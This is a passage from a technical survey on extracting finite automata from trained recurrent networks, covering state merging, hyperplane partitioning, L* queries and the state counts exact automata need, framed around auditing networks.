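Their remedy was to build the clusters into the network. During training they replaced each hidden unit's value with either 0.2 or 0.8 before feeding it back, so that only finitely many hidden states were possible. On grammar 4 the network used six states, which minimisation reduced to the correct four. Training took about 30% more passes through the data. *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* gives a general reason for this kind of design, which is that ordinary training does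 not adjust the network for a quantisation applied afterwards. But the remedy produces a different network, so it doesn't help an auditor who must assess one already in use.

### Merging a tree of prefixes

State merging starts with a prefix tree, which has more states than needed, and reduces their number by combining them. The tree has one node for every prefix of the sampled strings. The root is the empty prefix, and each branch adds one symbol. Each node is labelled with the network's classification of its prefix. The tree is already an automaton that agrees with the network on every prefix in it, but its leaves have no outgoing transitions, so it rejects any string that continues past them. Merging nodes creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings of any length.

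The classic rule for merging is RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. It goes through the nodes from the shortest prefix to the longest and tries to merge each one with a state it has already kept. If the merged state has two different successors for the same symbol, RPNI merges those too and continues down the tree. It undoes the whole attempt if an accepting node would be merged with a rejecting one. A node that can't merge with any kept state becomes a new state.

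In the parity example, RPNI can recover the correct automaton from correct labels for the seven strings of up to two symbols, counting the empty one. The accepted strings are 1, 01 and 10. RPNI first tries to merge the node for 0 with the root. Both reject and their successors are compatible, so they merge and the root gains a loop on 0. The node for 1 accepts, so it can't merge with the root and becomes a second state. The node for 10 also accepts and merges with the second state, which gains its own loop on 0. The node for 11 rejects and merges with the root.

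RPNI merges states unless doing so would contradict the labels, so it merges too many when the sample contains too few contradictions. If the sample for grammar 4 contains no string with 000, every label is "accept" and the whole tree merges into one state. An auditor can get as many labels as needed from the network, but must still choose the right strings to label.

On real data, a transducer learned from labels alone can do poorly on new words. Ginn and colleagues compared transducers extracted from networks' hidden states with those built by OSTIA, an algorithm that merges states in a prefix tree of input and output examples without using a neural network. OSTIA always reproduces its training examples, but it got none of the held-out Zulu word forms right, while the extracted transducer got 69% right. Swahili was an exception, with 57% for OSTIA and 53% for the extracted transducer.

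Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, use the hidden states as extra evidence about which nodes belong together. They store the network's hidden state at each node and merge two nodes only if both accept or both reject and their hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$ point in nearly the same direction:

$$\cos(h_1, h_2) > 1 - \kappa$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. $\kappa$ is usually set to 0.01. In the grammar 4 example, this condition can keep the prefixes 0 and 00 apart even if no string in the sample contains 000, as long as the network represents the two prefixes differently.

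The threshold has a basis in the mathematics of simple recurrent networks, whose hidden units take values between −1 and 1. As the weights grow, the units are pushed towards the two extremes, which is called saturation. In a fully saturated network with 100 units, two different hidden states differ in at least one entry, so their cosine is at most 0.98. Requiring more than 0.99 therefore merges only identical ones. For a partly saturated network with $d$ units, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance between a hidden state and its saturated version, after scaling both to length 1. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that two hidden states that pass the test have the same saturated version if

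$$\sqrt{\kappa} < \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - \varepsilon\right)$$

With 100 units and $\kappa = 0.01$, this holds only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.03. They saw no need to measure saturation in their experiments, because a very small $\kappa$ worked.

Unlike RPNI, Merrill and Tsilivis's method does not merge the successors of merged nodes. A merged node keeps all the transitions of both originals, so one symbol may lead to several next states. The resulting nondeterministic automaton accepts a string if any of its possible paths ends in an accepting state, and standard methods can convert it into a DFA that accepts the same strings. Suppose that two merged nodes both reject, and a 0 leads from one to an accepting node and from the other to a rejecting one. The automaton now accepts the sample string that led to the rejecting node, although the network rejects it. Requiring matching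 labels therefore doesn't guarantee continued agreement on the sample, although Merrill and Tsilivis state that it does. The similarity condition has to prevent such cases.

### Results of merging by similarity

Merrill and Tsilivis trained simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units on the Tomita grammars. Each network reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings longer than those in its training set. They built prefix trees from 300 strings, each ten symbols long, and tested the automata on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. They repeated the extraction with five different samples. For grammars 1 to 6, they recovered the correct automaton every time. For grammar 7, they recovered it in three of the five runs, and the average accuracy was 99.62%.

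In the same experiment, k-means with $k = 20$ did as well as merging on the first six grammars, but on grammar 7 it produced a single-state automaton with 57.35% accuracy, close to chance. Clustering can succeed on grammar 7, since Wang and colleagues extracted correct automata for it from their second-order networks. The comparison covers only one hard grammar and one type of network, so it is weak evidence that merging is better in general. All the networks had learned their grammars perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show how well merging reproduces a network's mistakes.

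The amount of data needed varied widely between grammars. About 25 strings were enough for grammar 5. In a separate series with strings of 15 symbols, grammar 7 first yielded its minimal automaton at 135 strings and still did not do so reliably at 500. On grammar 2, a threshold of $\kappa = 0.5$ merged so many nodes that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A value of 0.4 gave a nearly minimal automaton, and a very strict threshold gave a correct one with many redundant states, which minimisation removed. Setting $\kappa$ too low is therefore safer than setting it too high, as long as there are enough strings for some nodes to merge.

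More surprisingly, Merrill and Tsilivis found that extraction from a network for grammar 6 needed far fewer strings after 20 passes through the training data than after 2, even though the network had 100% accuracy on the development set at both points. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall during training, although it sometimes rose sharply for a while. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that continued training increases saturation and so draws equivalent hidden states together.

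van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, observed this directly in a network with 100 units that learned parity from all strings of up to ten symbols. After every pass they built an automaton by giving each distinct hidden state its own state. At first it grew into a complete tree of the training strings. Once the training error reached zero, hidden states began to coincide, until the automaton was finite and the network was correct on strings far longer than any it had seen. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every future output. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't tell an auditor how easy extraction will be, because the hidden states may still be merging after the errors have gone.

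Other researchers have changed the criterion for merging. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* gives every pair of nodes a score from 0 to 2, with 2 for opposite labels, and merges pairs that score below a threshold. Huang and colleagues, whose monitors output risk scores, base merges on statistical evidence about risk.

### Fixing the number of states in advance

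K-means requires choosing $k$ before knowing how many states the network needs. Quantisation and merging by similarity don't require $k$, but their parameters, $q$ and $\kappa$, also influence the number of states. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud start with the whole space of hidden states as one region and divide it only when something goes wrong. They build the automaton with L*, an algorithm that learns by querying the network on individual strings, and use the regions to check L*'s candidate automata and find counterexamples.

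A region needs dividing if it contains both accepting and rejecting hidden states, or if it merges two strings that L*'s automaton and the network treat differently. Given two conflicting hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$, the dividing surface is the set of points $x$ with

$$(h_2 - h_1)\cdot\left(x - \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}\right) = 0$$

A flat surface halfway between the two points splits the region, so everything in it is grouped with the nearer point. Weiss and colleagues had earlier used a trained classifier for this step, but using one here made extraction significantly slower for both LSTMs and GRUs.

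Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita grammars and 20 other regular languages, using networks with 16 hidden units and a limit of ten seconds per extraction. The automaton agreed with the network on every string tested for 25 of 27 LSTMs and 23 of 27 GRUs. The tests covered all strings of up to 15 symbols, or up to ten for languages with a three-letter alphabet, so the results don't depend on a random sample, but they don't cover longer strings.

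The number of regions can differ greatly from the number of states. For grammar 7, the LSTM's hidden states ended up in 12 regions, but the automaton had five states. Large automata can be hard to find, even though the number of states doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The worst case was the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1, which needs 32 states, one for each combination of the last five symbols. When extraction from the LSTM ran out of time, it had produced 17 regions and an automaton with 28 states, which agreed with the network on only 68% of strings.

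They also tried k-means as a starting point. This avoided some of the divisions, but computing the clusters took about as long as those divisions would have.

One of the successful extractions was from a network that had learned the wrong language. The LSTM for grammar 5, which should accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, was only 83% accurate. It accepted every string it should have, but half of the strings it accepted were wrong. A network that accepted all strings of even length would get the same scores. The extracted automaton agreed with the LSTM on every string tested, so it reproduced the mistake. It had four states, the same number as the correct automaton for grammar 5, so an auditor could not have detected the mistake from the state count alone.

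## How is an automaton learned by putting queries to the network?

The network can label as many strings as state merging needs, but someone has to choose the strings. The L* algorithm chooses them itself. Angluin (1987) designed it in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* to learn an unknown regular language from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

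L* needs both membership and equivalence queries. Any finite set of membership answers fits infinitely many regular languages, so membership queries alone can't confirm that a proposed automaton is correct. Equivalence queries alone would be enough in principle, because the learner could propose every automaton in turn, but no algorithm that uses only equivalence queries can identify automata in polynomial time.

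### The observation table

L* records the answers in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a continuation. A cell contains 1 if the prefix followed by the continuation is in the language, and 0 if not. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two prefixes with different rows need different states. Prefixes with equal rows may still need different states if the columns don't yet include a continuation that separates them.

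The rows form two groups. The upper group holds the prefixes that may become states, and at first it contains only the empty prefix. The lower group holds every one-symbol extension of these prefixes, which L* needs for the transitions. The table must meet two conditions before L* can read an automaton off it:

- **Closedness.** Every lower row equals some upper row. Without this, some transition would have no state to lead to. L* repairs the table by moving the unmatched prefix to the upper group and adding its extensions below.
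- **Consistency.** If two upper prefixes have equal rows, adding the same symbol to both gives equal rows again. Without this, one state would need two different next states for that symbol. If the extensions by a symbol $\sigma$ differ in the column for $e$, L* adds a column for $\sigma e$, which separates the two prefixes.

Each distinct upper row then becomes a state, and the row of the empty prefix is the start state. A state accepts if its cell for the empty continuation is 1. From the state of a prefix $u$, the symbol $\sigma$ leads to the state whose row matches that of $u\sigma$. L* submits this automaton as an equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, L* adds it and all its prefixes to the upper group, fills the empty cells with membership queries and checks the two conditions again.

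### A run on three states

In *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr (2019) works through the language of strings that repeat ab zero or more times. The minimal automaton for this language has three states: an accepting state for complete pairs, a state for a pair that still lacks its b, and a sink.

The table starts with one column, for the empty continuation. The empty prefix gets a 1, and its extensions a and b each get a 0. No upper row contains a 0, so the table isn't closed. L* moves a to the upper group and adds aa, which gets a 0, and ab, which gets a 1. Every lower row now matches an upper row, and L* proposes a two-state automaton. Both symbols lead from the start state to the second state, because a and b have equal rows. Reading a in the second state leaves the automaton there, and reading b returns it to the start. This automaton wrongly accepts bb, and we can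 suppose the teacher returns it as the counterexample.

L* adds b and bb to the upper group and their extensions to the lower one. The prefixes a and b still have equal rows, but ab is in the language and bb is not, so the table is inconsistent. L* adds a column for the continuation b.

| Prefix | Group | Followed by nothing | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | upper | 1 | 0 |
| a | upper | 0 | 1 |
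| b | upper | 0 | 0 |
| bb | upper | 0 | 0 |
| ab | lower | 1 | 0 |
| aa, ba, bba, bbb | lower | 0 | 0 |

The upper group now has three different rows, and the row with two 0s is the sink. The resulting automaton is correct. L* used two equivalence queries, plus membership queries on 14 different strings.

### How many queries L* needs

Suppose the minimal automaton for the language has $n$ states. Prefixes with different rows are separable, so the table never has more than $n$ different rows and no proposal has more than $n$ states. After each counterexample, the next proposal has more states, because any other automaton that fits the table needs more states than the one just rejected. At most $n-1$ proposals can therefore fail, so L* returns the minimal automaton after at most $n$ equivalence queries.

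The number of membership queries also depends on the number of symbols in the alphabet, $k$, and the length of the longest counterexample, $m$. The upper group starts with one prefix, gains at most $n-1$ through repairs to closedness and at most $m$ from each counterexample. With the extensions and at most $n$ columns, the table has at most

$$(k+1)\,n\,\bigl(n + m(n-1)\bigr)$$

cells. For the example, this gives 63, well above the number of strings L* actually needed. The bound grows with $m$, so a long counterexample can be expensive even when the automaton is small.

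### Replacing the perfect teacher

One can answer a membership query by simply running the trained network on the string, but the network can't be used to answer an equivalence query. Its hidden states don't form a finite list to compare with the proposed automaton, and for some types of recurrent network no algorithm can decide whether the two are equivalent. The network's language may also be non-regular, in which case $n$ is infinite and L* would never finish.

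Weiss and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to apply L* to a given recurrent network. In place of a perfect answer they use a second hypothesis about the network, built from its hidden states. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and turn these into an automaton with the search that Omlin and Giles used for their boxes. If this automaton and the one from L* disagree on a string, at least one of them is wrong about the network, and running the network on the string shows which. The comparison works as follows:

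1. Search the regions outwards from $h_0$, and follow the L* automaton along the same strings. Record which L* state goes with each region.
2. If the network and the L* automaton classify a string differently during this search, return the string as a counterexample.
3. If two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same region but to different L* states, find a continuation $s$ that separates those states. One always exists, because the L* automaton is minimal.
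4. Run the network on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$. If it disagrees with the L* automaton on either, return that string as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise the network itself treats $w_1$ and $w_2$ differently, so the region is too coarse. Split it between their two hidden states and search again.
6. Accept the L* automaton if the search ends without a conflict.

The toy parity network that starts at 0.05 illustrates the procedure and its weakness. L* proposes the two-state parity automaton from the shortest strings. All hidden states are in one region at first. Reading 1 takes the network to 0.90, which is still in that region, but takes the L* automaton from "even" to "odd". The network and the L* automaton both reject the empty string and accept 1, so the region wrongly groups two different states, and the method splits it about halfway between 0.05 and 0.90. The next search finds no conflict, and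 the method accepts the automaton, even though the network rejects 1000 and the automaton accepts it. Weiss and colleagues say that agreement between the two hypotheses does not guarantee agreement with the network.

L* can underestimate the number of states an exact automaton needs, but it cannot overestimate it. Every counterexample is a string that the network and the proposed automaton classify differently, and the network's answers distinguish any two states of the L* automaton, so an exact automaton needs at least as many states. Clustering does not guarantee this, because badly drawn clusters can add states that correspond to nothing in the network's behavior. An auditor can therefore take a large L* automaton as evidence of complicated behavior, but a small one may only mean that the search for counterexamples stopped too soon.

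Two precautions make the method less likely to stop too early. First, the initial split uses the ten entries of the hidden state that differ most between the conflicting vectors, which gives up to 1,024 regions. Each later split adds one region, with a boundary set by a support vector machine, a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. Second, before accepting an automaton, the method tries either 100 random strings of up to ten symbols or two known strings, one accepted and one rejected. In the toy network, roughly 3% of such random strings expose the error, so 100 of them would probably include at least one that does.

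Weiss and colleagues removed both precautions for the longer 2022 version of their paper, and the method then usually accepted the first automaton L* proposed. Most of these automata had about two states and agreed with their networks on only 54–75% of strings.

### Speed and fidelity

With the precautions in place, the method recovered the correct automaton from GRUs trained on all seven Tomita grammars, in under a second each. The main experiment used 180 two-layer networks, half GRUs and half LSTMs, with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500. They had learned random languages with alphabets of three or five symbols and minimal automata of five or ten states. Each extraction was limited to 30 seconds. Weiss and colleagues then applied quantisation to the same networks, with two intervals per entry and a limit of 500 seconds. They also applied k-means with seven values of $k$ up to 31 and kept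 the best result.

Each row of the table gives averages over ten networks for the hardest languages, those with ten states and three symbols. Fidelity is measured on random strings of 1,000 symbols. Coverage is the share of these strings for which the quantised automaton had every transition it needed.

| Network | L*: time | L*: states | L*: fidelity | Quantisation: states | Quantisation: coverage | k-means: time | k-means: fidelity |
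|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 31 s | 68 | 88% | 77,538 | 31% | 53 s | 67% |
| LSTM, 100 | 21 s | 23 | 99% | 83,402 | 2% | 63 s | 74% |
| LSTM, 500 | 16 s | 10 | 100% | 64,720 | 0% | 251 s | 89% |
| GRU, 50 | 29 s | 76 | 92% | 100,417 | 14% | 28 s | 83% |
| GRU, 100 | 14 s | 23 | 100% | 103,488 | 6% | 27 s | 94% |
| GRU, 500 | 12 s | 10 | 100% | 82,378 | 0% | 93 s | 98% |

Quantisation creates at least $2^{50}$ boxes here, and most runs reached the time limit with many transitions still missing. The extracted automata agreed almost perfectly with the networks on the strings they covered, but perhaps only because nearly every hidden state had its own box. K-means was more competitive, and did as well as L* on GRUs that had learned five-state languages. On the LSTMs for those languages, its fidelity on the longest strings was between 79% and 97%. Weiss and colleagues do not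 explain why the two types of network differed.

L* was slowest and least faithful on the smallest networks, which had also learned their languages least well. The size of a network's hidden state was not an obstacle in itself. In the original paper, 36 of 54 extractions recovered exactly the language on which the network had been trained. One stopped much too early, with a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language, and the reported averages imply a fidelity of roughly 80%.

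Random strings alone can also supply counterexamples. On the Tomita grammars, L* with up to 1,000 random strings per equivalence query found all seven automata, taking about ten seconds for each. For grammars 3, 4 and 7, even the partition method got its first counterexample from its random strings.

Balanced parentheses, mixed with the letters a to z, gave a different result. The language isn't regular, but L* can approximate it with automata that handle nesting up to some depth. A string with deeper nesting is then a counterexample. Such strings rarely occur at random. Of the 614,656 four-symbol strings over this alphabet, only (()) has balanced parentheses nested two deep.

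In 400 seconds, random sampling reached depth 2 on a GRU and depth 3 on an LSTM, and the automata agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of their training strings. The partition method reached depth 8 on both networks, with 99.98% agreement. It never took more than 14 seconds to find a counterexample, while random sampling once took 232 seconds. Its counterexamples were also easier to read, such as (()) for the GRU, where random sampling found (()i)ma.

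### Errors in networks that had passed their tests

One of the last counterexamples from the GRU was a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network wrongly accepted. The network had made no mistakes on its roughly 44,700 training strings, and random sampling did not find the error. The next automaton no longer described balanced parentheses up to any fixed depth, because L* had begun to encode the network's mistakes on deeply nested strings.

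An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample other than the valid address Weiss and colleagues had supplied at the start. K-means produced an automaton that rejected every string.

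Another LSTM was trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with letters among them. Seven states, including the sink, are enough for this language. L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds, but the search through the regions continued and, 85 seconds later, found that the network accepted aca11, which contains no digit but 1. This network, too, had classified all its training and test data correctly. A procedure that checked the automaton against the correct labels instead of the network would have stopped at the seven-state proposal and missed the mistake.

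A GRU trained on simple lists in a bracket notation gave similar results. It also had 100% training and test accuracy, but it accepted a list that began with an item and two commas and never closed.

Weiss and colleagues also extended the method to networks that predict the next symbol. Such a network is trained only on valid strings and doesn't classify them, so they count a string as accepted if the network gives each symbol, and then the end of the string, at least some minimum probability. When they applied L* to a GRU trained on three kinds of brackets, the automaton grew to 26 states as L* learned new patterns of nesting. The next counterexample increased it to 47 states, and the new ones reflected badly balanced strings that the network accepts.

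The length of counterexamples also mattered for this network. When Weiss and colleagues drew test strings from the network's own predictions instead of searching the regions, the first counterexample had 57 symbols. L* spent the rest of the 400 seconds filling in its table and never proposed another automaton. With samples of at most ten symbols, it proposed 23 automata, but the last one accepted strings such as ]]]}, which the network rejects.

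### When time runs out

If time runs out first, the method returns the last automaton that L* proposed, whose fidelity varies widely. After 400 seconds, the automaton for the digit-counting network had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training string and at least 99.9% of random ones. The one for the list network matched the network on every string tested, but it had 441 states, while the intended language needs six. The one for the email network had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training set was close to chance.

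Allowing more time for extraction improves the automaton's agreement with the network only slowly. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from 40 networks that had learned their ten-state languages poorly, with average test accuracies of 74% to 79%. With a limit of 50 seconds, the automata agreed with the networks on 76–86% of random strings of 1,000 symbols. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, they agreed on 81–90% but had several times as many states.

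The bottleneck was L*, not the search for counterexamples. An equivalence check took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but in every 1,000-second run the membership queries that followed one counterexample took more than five minutes. Returning the automaton built from the regions would not have helped, because it agreed with the networks on only 62–70% of the same strings and hardly improved with time. Weiss and colleagues suggest replacing L* with a more efficient variant, such as the TTT algorithm.

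### Random strings in place of equivalence queries

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, run L* using the network's outputs to answer membership queries and a random sample in place of each equivalence query. The sample grows with each proposed automaton, according to the formula given earlier. The method doesn't use the network's hidden states, so an auditor can apply it to a network whose internals are secret, or to any other model that classifies sequences.

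Because the network's language may not be regular, their version of L* has limits on the number of states and the length of membership queries. If it exceeds either, it returns its last proposal. What it can promise depends on how it ends. If a proposal passes its random test, the usual sampling bound on disagreement applies, with the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If the algorithm reaches a limit, its last proposal has failed the test, with $k$ disagreements among $r$ strings. Mayr derives a weaker bound for this case:

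$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{r-k}\left(\ln\binom{r}{k} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the tenth proposal is tested on 199 strings. If it disagrees with the network on five of them, the observed disagreement is 2.5% and the formula gives an upper limit of about 13%. This is very cautious, since an exact binomial calculation gives about 5%.

Mayr tested the method on LSTMs, including some that had learned badly. One misclassified 43% of its test strings. In 20 runs with a limit of ten states, the algorithm always exceeded the limit and returned six different automata with 11 to 13 states. All of them disagreed with the network on less than 5% of test strings, so an extraction that reaches its limit can still match the network closely. For another LSTM, with an error rate of 33% and a limit on query length, 20 runs produced 11 different automata with 4 to 27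 states, and none met the 5% target. Results varied between runs on the same network because the random samples supplied different counterexamples. An auditor who extracts only one automaton would not see this variation.

The most worrying case for an audit is an LSTM that learned which sequences of actions are valid on a shopping website. It made one mistake on 16,000 test sequences. It also accepted a sequence of eight actions in which a customer puts a product in the cart, empties the cart and then buys. Most of the extracted automata contain the rule against buying from an empty cart and reject this sequence. An auditor who checked the rule on one of these automata could wrongly conclude that the network follows it.

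In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) have the auditor specify a rule, then learn an approximate automaton for the strings that the network accepts and the rule forbids. They don't first build an automaton for the whole network, because it might omit the violations. The method still relies on random samples containing such strings, so it may find none if they are rare.

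### Weighting answers by confidence

L* gives every answer the same weight. The toy parity network rejects the string 0 with a hidden state of 0.0025 and the string 1000 with 0.44, close to the threshold of 0.5, but L* must reproduce both rejections. If many answers are near the threshold, L* may add states to capture distinctions that the network makes only by a small margin.

Wu (2020), in *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles*, lets the automaton ignore weak answers. A network's output $Q(x)$ is a score between −1 and 1, whose sign is the answer and whose size is the confidence. The distance between the network and an automaton $A$ is the total confidence of the answers that $A$ gets wrong:

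$$d(Q, A) = \sum_{x} |Q(x)| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\operatorname{sgn} Q(x) \neq A(x)\}$$

Here $A(x)$ is 1 if the automaton accepts $x$ and −1 if it rejects it. The aim is to find the smallest automaton whose distance from the network is at most $\eta$. The sum must be finite, and discounting long strings can make it so. A finite set of strings then accounts for all but $\eta$ of the total confidence, and some automaton classifies all of these strings as the network does. A solution therefore always exists, even if the network's language is not regular.

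Finding the smallest suitable automaton appears to be hard. Wu's fast algorithm explores states in order of distance from the start and never uses more states than that automaton has. But it tests each state using only one string that leads to it, so a few misleading answers can produce a wrong transition that affects many other strings. The guaranteed limit on its error grows exponentially with the square of the number of states.

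Wu also wrote the problem as a set of constraints for general-purpose solvers, which keep the error within the limit but may take a very long time. On languages defined by the number of 1s modulo $n$, the faster solver's running time grew roughly exponentially with $n$. Wu did not prove that every method must be this slow, and these languages may be unusually difficult.

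## What does an exact automaton cost?

A proof about the network itself requires an exact automaton, which may not exist. If one exists, it may have far too many states to store, let alone read. Even a small one may be hard to find, or hard to distinguish from an automaton that is nearly right.

### Whether an exact automaton exists

No finite automaton exactly matches the toy parity network that starts at 0.05, even though the network's memory is a single number. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved the much more general result that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Each unit in their networks computes a weighted sum of the units' previous values and the input, using ordinary fractions as weights, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

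The unlimited memory is in the digits of a unit's value. One unit can hold a stack of bits, a list that gives access only to its most recent entry. The unit's value $q$ is a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 on the stack and the digit 3 for each 1. Adding a 0 to the stack changes $q$ to $q/4 + 1/4$, and adding a 1 changes it to $q/4 + 3/4$. If the stack starts empty, with $q = 0$, adding a 0 and then a 1 gives 1/4 and then 13/16. To read the top entry, the network computes $4q - 2$ and clips the result, which gives 1 here. To remove that entry, it computes $4q - 3$, which returns $q$ to 1/4.

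Two such stacks and a finite control are enough to simulate a Turing machine, and 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal one, which can run any program. Such networks can recognise balanced parentheses and other non-regular languages, which no finite automaton can recognise exactly. If every unit could output only 0 or 1, the network would have finitely many hidden states and would be a finite automaton.

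Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain why this result applies little to networks in use. The construction may keep computing for any length of time after reading the input, but a practical classifier takes one step per symbol and then answers. The construction also needs unlimited precision, and a 32-bit number can store a stack of only about 15 zeros. Finally, training is unlikely to find such carefully arranged weights.

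With limited precision, an exact automaton always exists if the alphabet is finite. Suppose that the hidden state consists of $D$ numbers with $p$ bits each. There are then at most

$$2^{pD}$$

different hidden states, and giving each one its own state produces an exact automaton, as *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) points out. The bound has no practical use. A small network with 16 units and 32-bit numbers has up to $2^{512}$ hidden states, or about $10^{154}$. For an LSTM, the second memory vector doubles the exponent.

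The condition on the alphabet can also be a problem. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that the inputs to recurrent networks are usually vectors of floating-point numbers. A computer can represent only finitely many such vectors, but a transition table would need an entry for each one in every state. Monitors that first sort their inputs into a few event types avoid this problem.

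Rounding makes the number of hidden states finite but changes which strings the network accepts. In exact arithmetic, the toy network accepts 0001 followed by up to 33 more 0s and rejects longer runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, its hidden state after 0001 rounds to exactly 1. Squaring 1 gives 1, so the network accepts the string no matter how many 0s follow. In 16-bit arithmetic, this already happens after 001. The network therefore rejects 001 followed by sixteen 0s at 32 bits but accepts it at 16 bits. An auditor should extract the automaton at the same precision the monitor will use.

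The bound counts every possible pattern of bits, but the network may reach only a few of them. In van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, so many hidden states coincided that the network reduced to a finite automaton. Such an automaton is certain to be exact only if two hidden states must match in every bit to count as the same. If the comparison allows a small tolerance, differences within it could grow on longer strings.

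### Counting

Counting is the most likely reason for a trained network to need a very large exact automaton. In an LSTM, each entry of the second memory vector follows the equation

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$$

where the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are between 0 and 1 and the proposed change $\tilde{c}_t$ is between −1 and 1. If both gates are at 1, the entry goes up by 1 when $\tilde{c}_t = 1$ and down by 1 when $\tilde{c}_t = -1$, so it can serve as a counter. All these values are at the ends of their ranges, where training can reach and hold them fairly easily.

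The corresponding equation for a GRU is

$$h_t = z_t\, h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\, \tilde{h}_t$$

Each number in a GRU's state is updated to a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it can't leave that range. A GRU can still count by taking smaller steps, but only up to some limit, and it has to hold its gates at precise intermediate values. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes GRUs as in some ways no more powerful than simple recurrent networks, although engineers often treat them as equivalent to LSTMs but needing less computation.

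Weiss and colleagues tested this on strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's. They trained an LSTM and a GRU, with ten units each, on examples with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM recognised the language correctly up to $n = 256$, and one of its memory entries rose and fell with the count. The GRU made mistakes within the training range. From $n = 39$ it also accepted strings with one b too many, and its units showed no clear counter. On 1,000 test strings, the LSTM was 100% accurate and the GRU 87%.

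The LSTM's counter was slightly imprecise. For example, it might go up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. Beyond $n = 256$, the network rejected the correct strings and accepted those with one extra b. An exact automaton would have to reproduce this drift as well as the counting.

A 32-bit counter in an LSTM stops at $2^{24}$, about 17 million, because adding 1 to that number no longer changes it. The LSTM is therefore strictly a finite machine, although Weiss and colleagues describe its counting as unbounded. An automaton that tracks one such counter exactly could still need millions of states.

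Counting takes far fewer states when the strings are short. If a network accepts strings with more 1s than 0s, and the automaton has to match it only on strings of up to $n$ symbols, the automaton needs exactly $n + 1$ states. The argument for even $n$ uses $n + 1$ prefixes, one for each lead (the number of 1s minus the number of 0s) from $-n/2$ to $n/2$. Each prefix contains only 0s or only 1s, except the prefix for lead 0, which is empty.

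Any two of them need different states. If both leads are zero or more, appending enough 0s to both strings brings the smaller lead to 0 and leaves the larger one positive, so the network accepts only the string with the larger lead. If both are zero or less, appending 1s until the larger lead is 1 leaves the smaller one at 0 or below, so the network again accepts only the string with the larger lead. If one is negative and the other positive, the network already accepts only the string with the positive lead. None of the strings in these tests has more than $n$ symbols.

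A counter with $n + 1$ states is enough, because it can stop at $-n/2$ and $n/2$. By the time a string goes past either end, too few symbols remain to change the answer. A monitor that alerts when failed steps outnumber successful ones needs 101 states for runs of up to 100 steps, and 1,001 for runs of up to 1,000. No finite number of states is enough for runs of every length.

### Small networks that need huge automata

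The number of states can also grow much faster than this, even without counting. For the language of strings of 0s and 1s in which the $k$-th symbol from the end is a 1, the minimal automaton has $2^k$ states.

An exact automaton needs at least $2^k$ states because it must distinguish all $2^k$ strings of length $k$. Any two of these strings differ at some position $i$. Appending $i - 1$ zeros to both makes that position the $k$-th from the end, so one string is then in the language and the other is not. This many states is also enough, because an automaton can use one state for each possible combination of the last $k$ symbols and treat missing symbols at the start as 0s.

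A recurrent network needs only $k$ units for the same task. At each step, the first unit stores the latest symbol, and each remaining unit copies the previous value of the unit before it. The network outputs the value of the last unit. With 20 units, this network is exact on strings of any length, but its minimal automaton has 1,048,576 states. The hyperplane method of Wickramasinghe and colleagues already ran out of time at $k = 5$.

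A nondeterministic automaton can recognise this language with only $k + 1$ states, by guessing which 1 is the $k$-th symbol from the end and then counting the remaining symbols. An extraction method that produces nondeterministic automata, such as merging by similarity, can therefore return a small automaton that becomes far larger when converted into a DFA.

A similar language needs far fewer states. An automaton can recognise strings with a 1 anywhere among the last $k$ symbols using only $k + 1$ states (21 for $k = 20$), which record how many symbols have followed the latest 1, up to a maximum of $k$. No smaller automaton can recognise this language. If two prefixes consist of a 1 followed by $i$ and $j$ zeros, with $i < j \le k$, then appending $k - 1 - i$ zeros to each leaves the 1 among the last $k$ symbols in the first string but not in the second, so the two prefixes must lead to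 different states.

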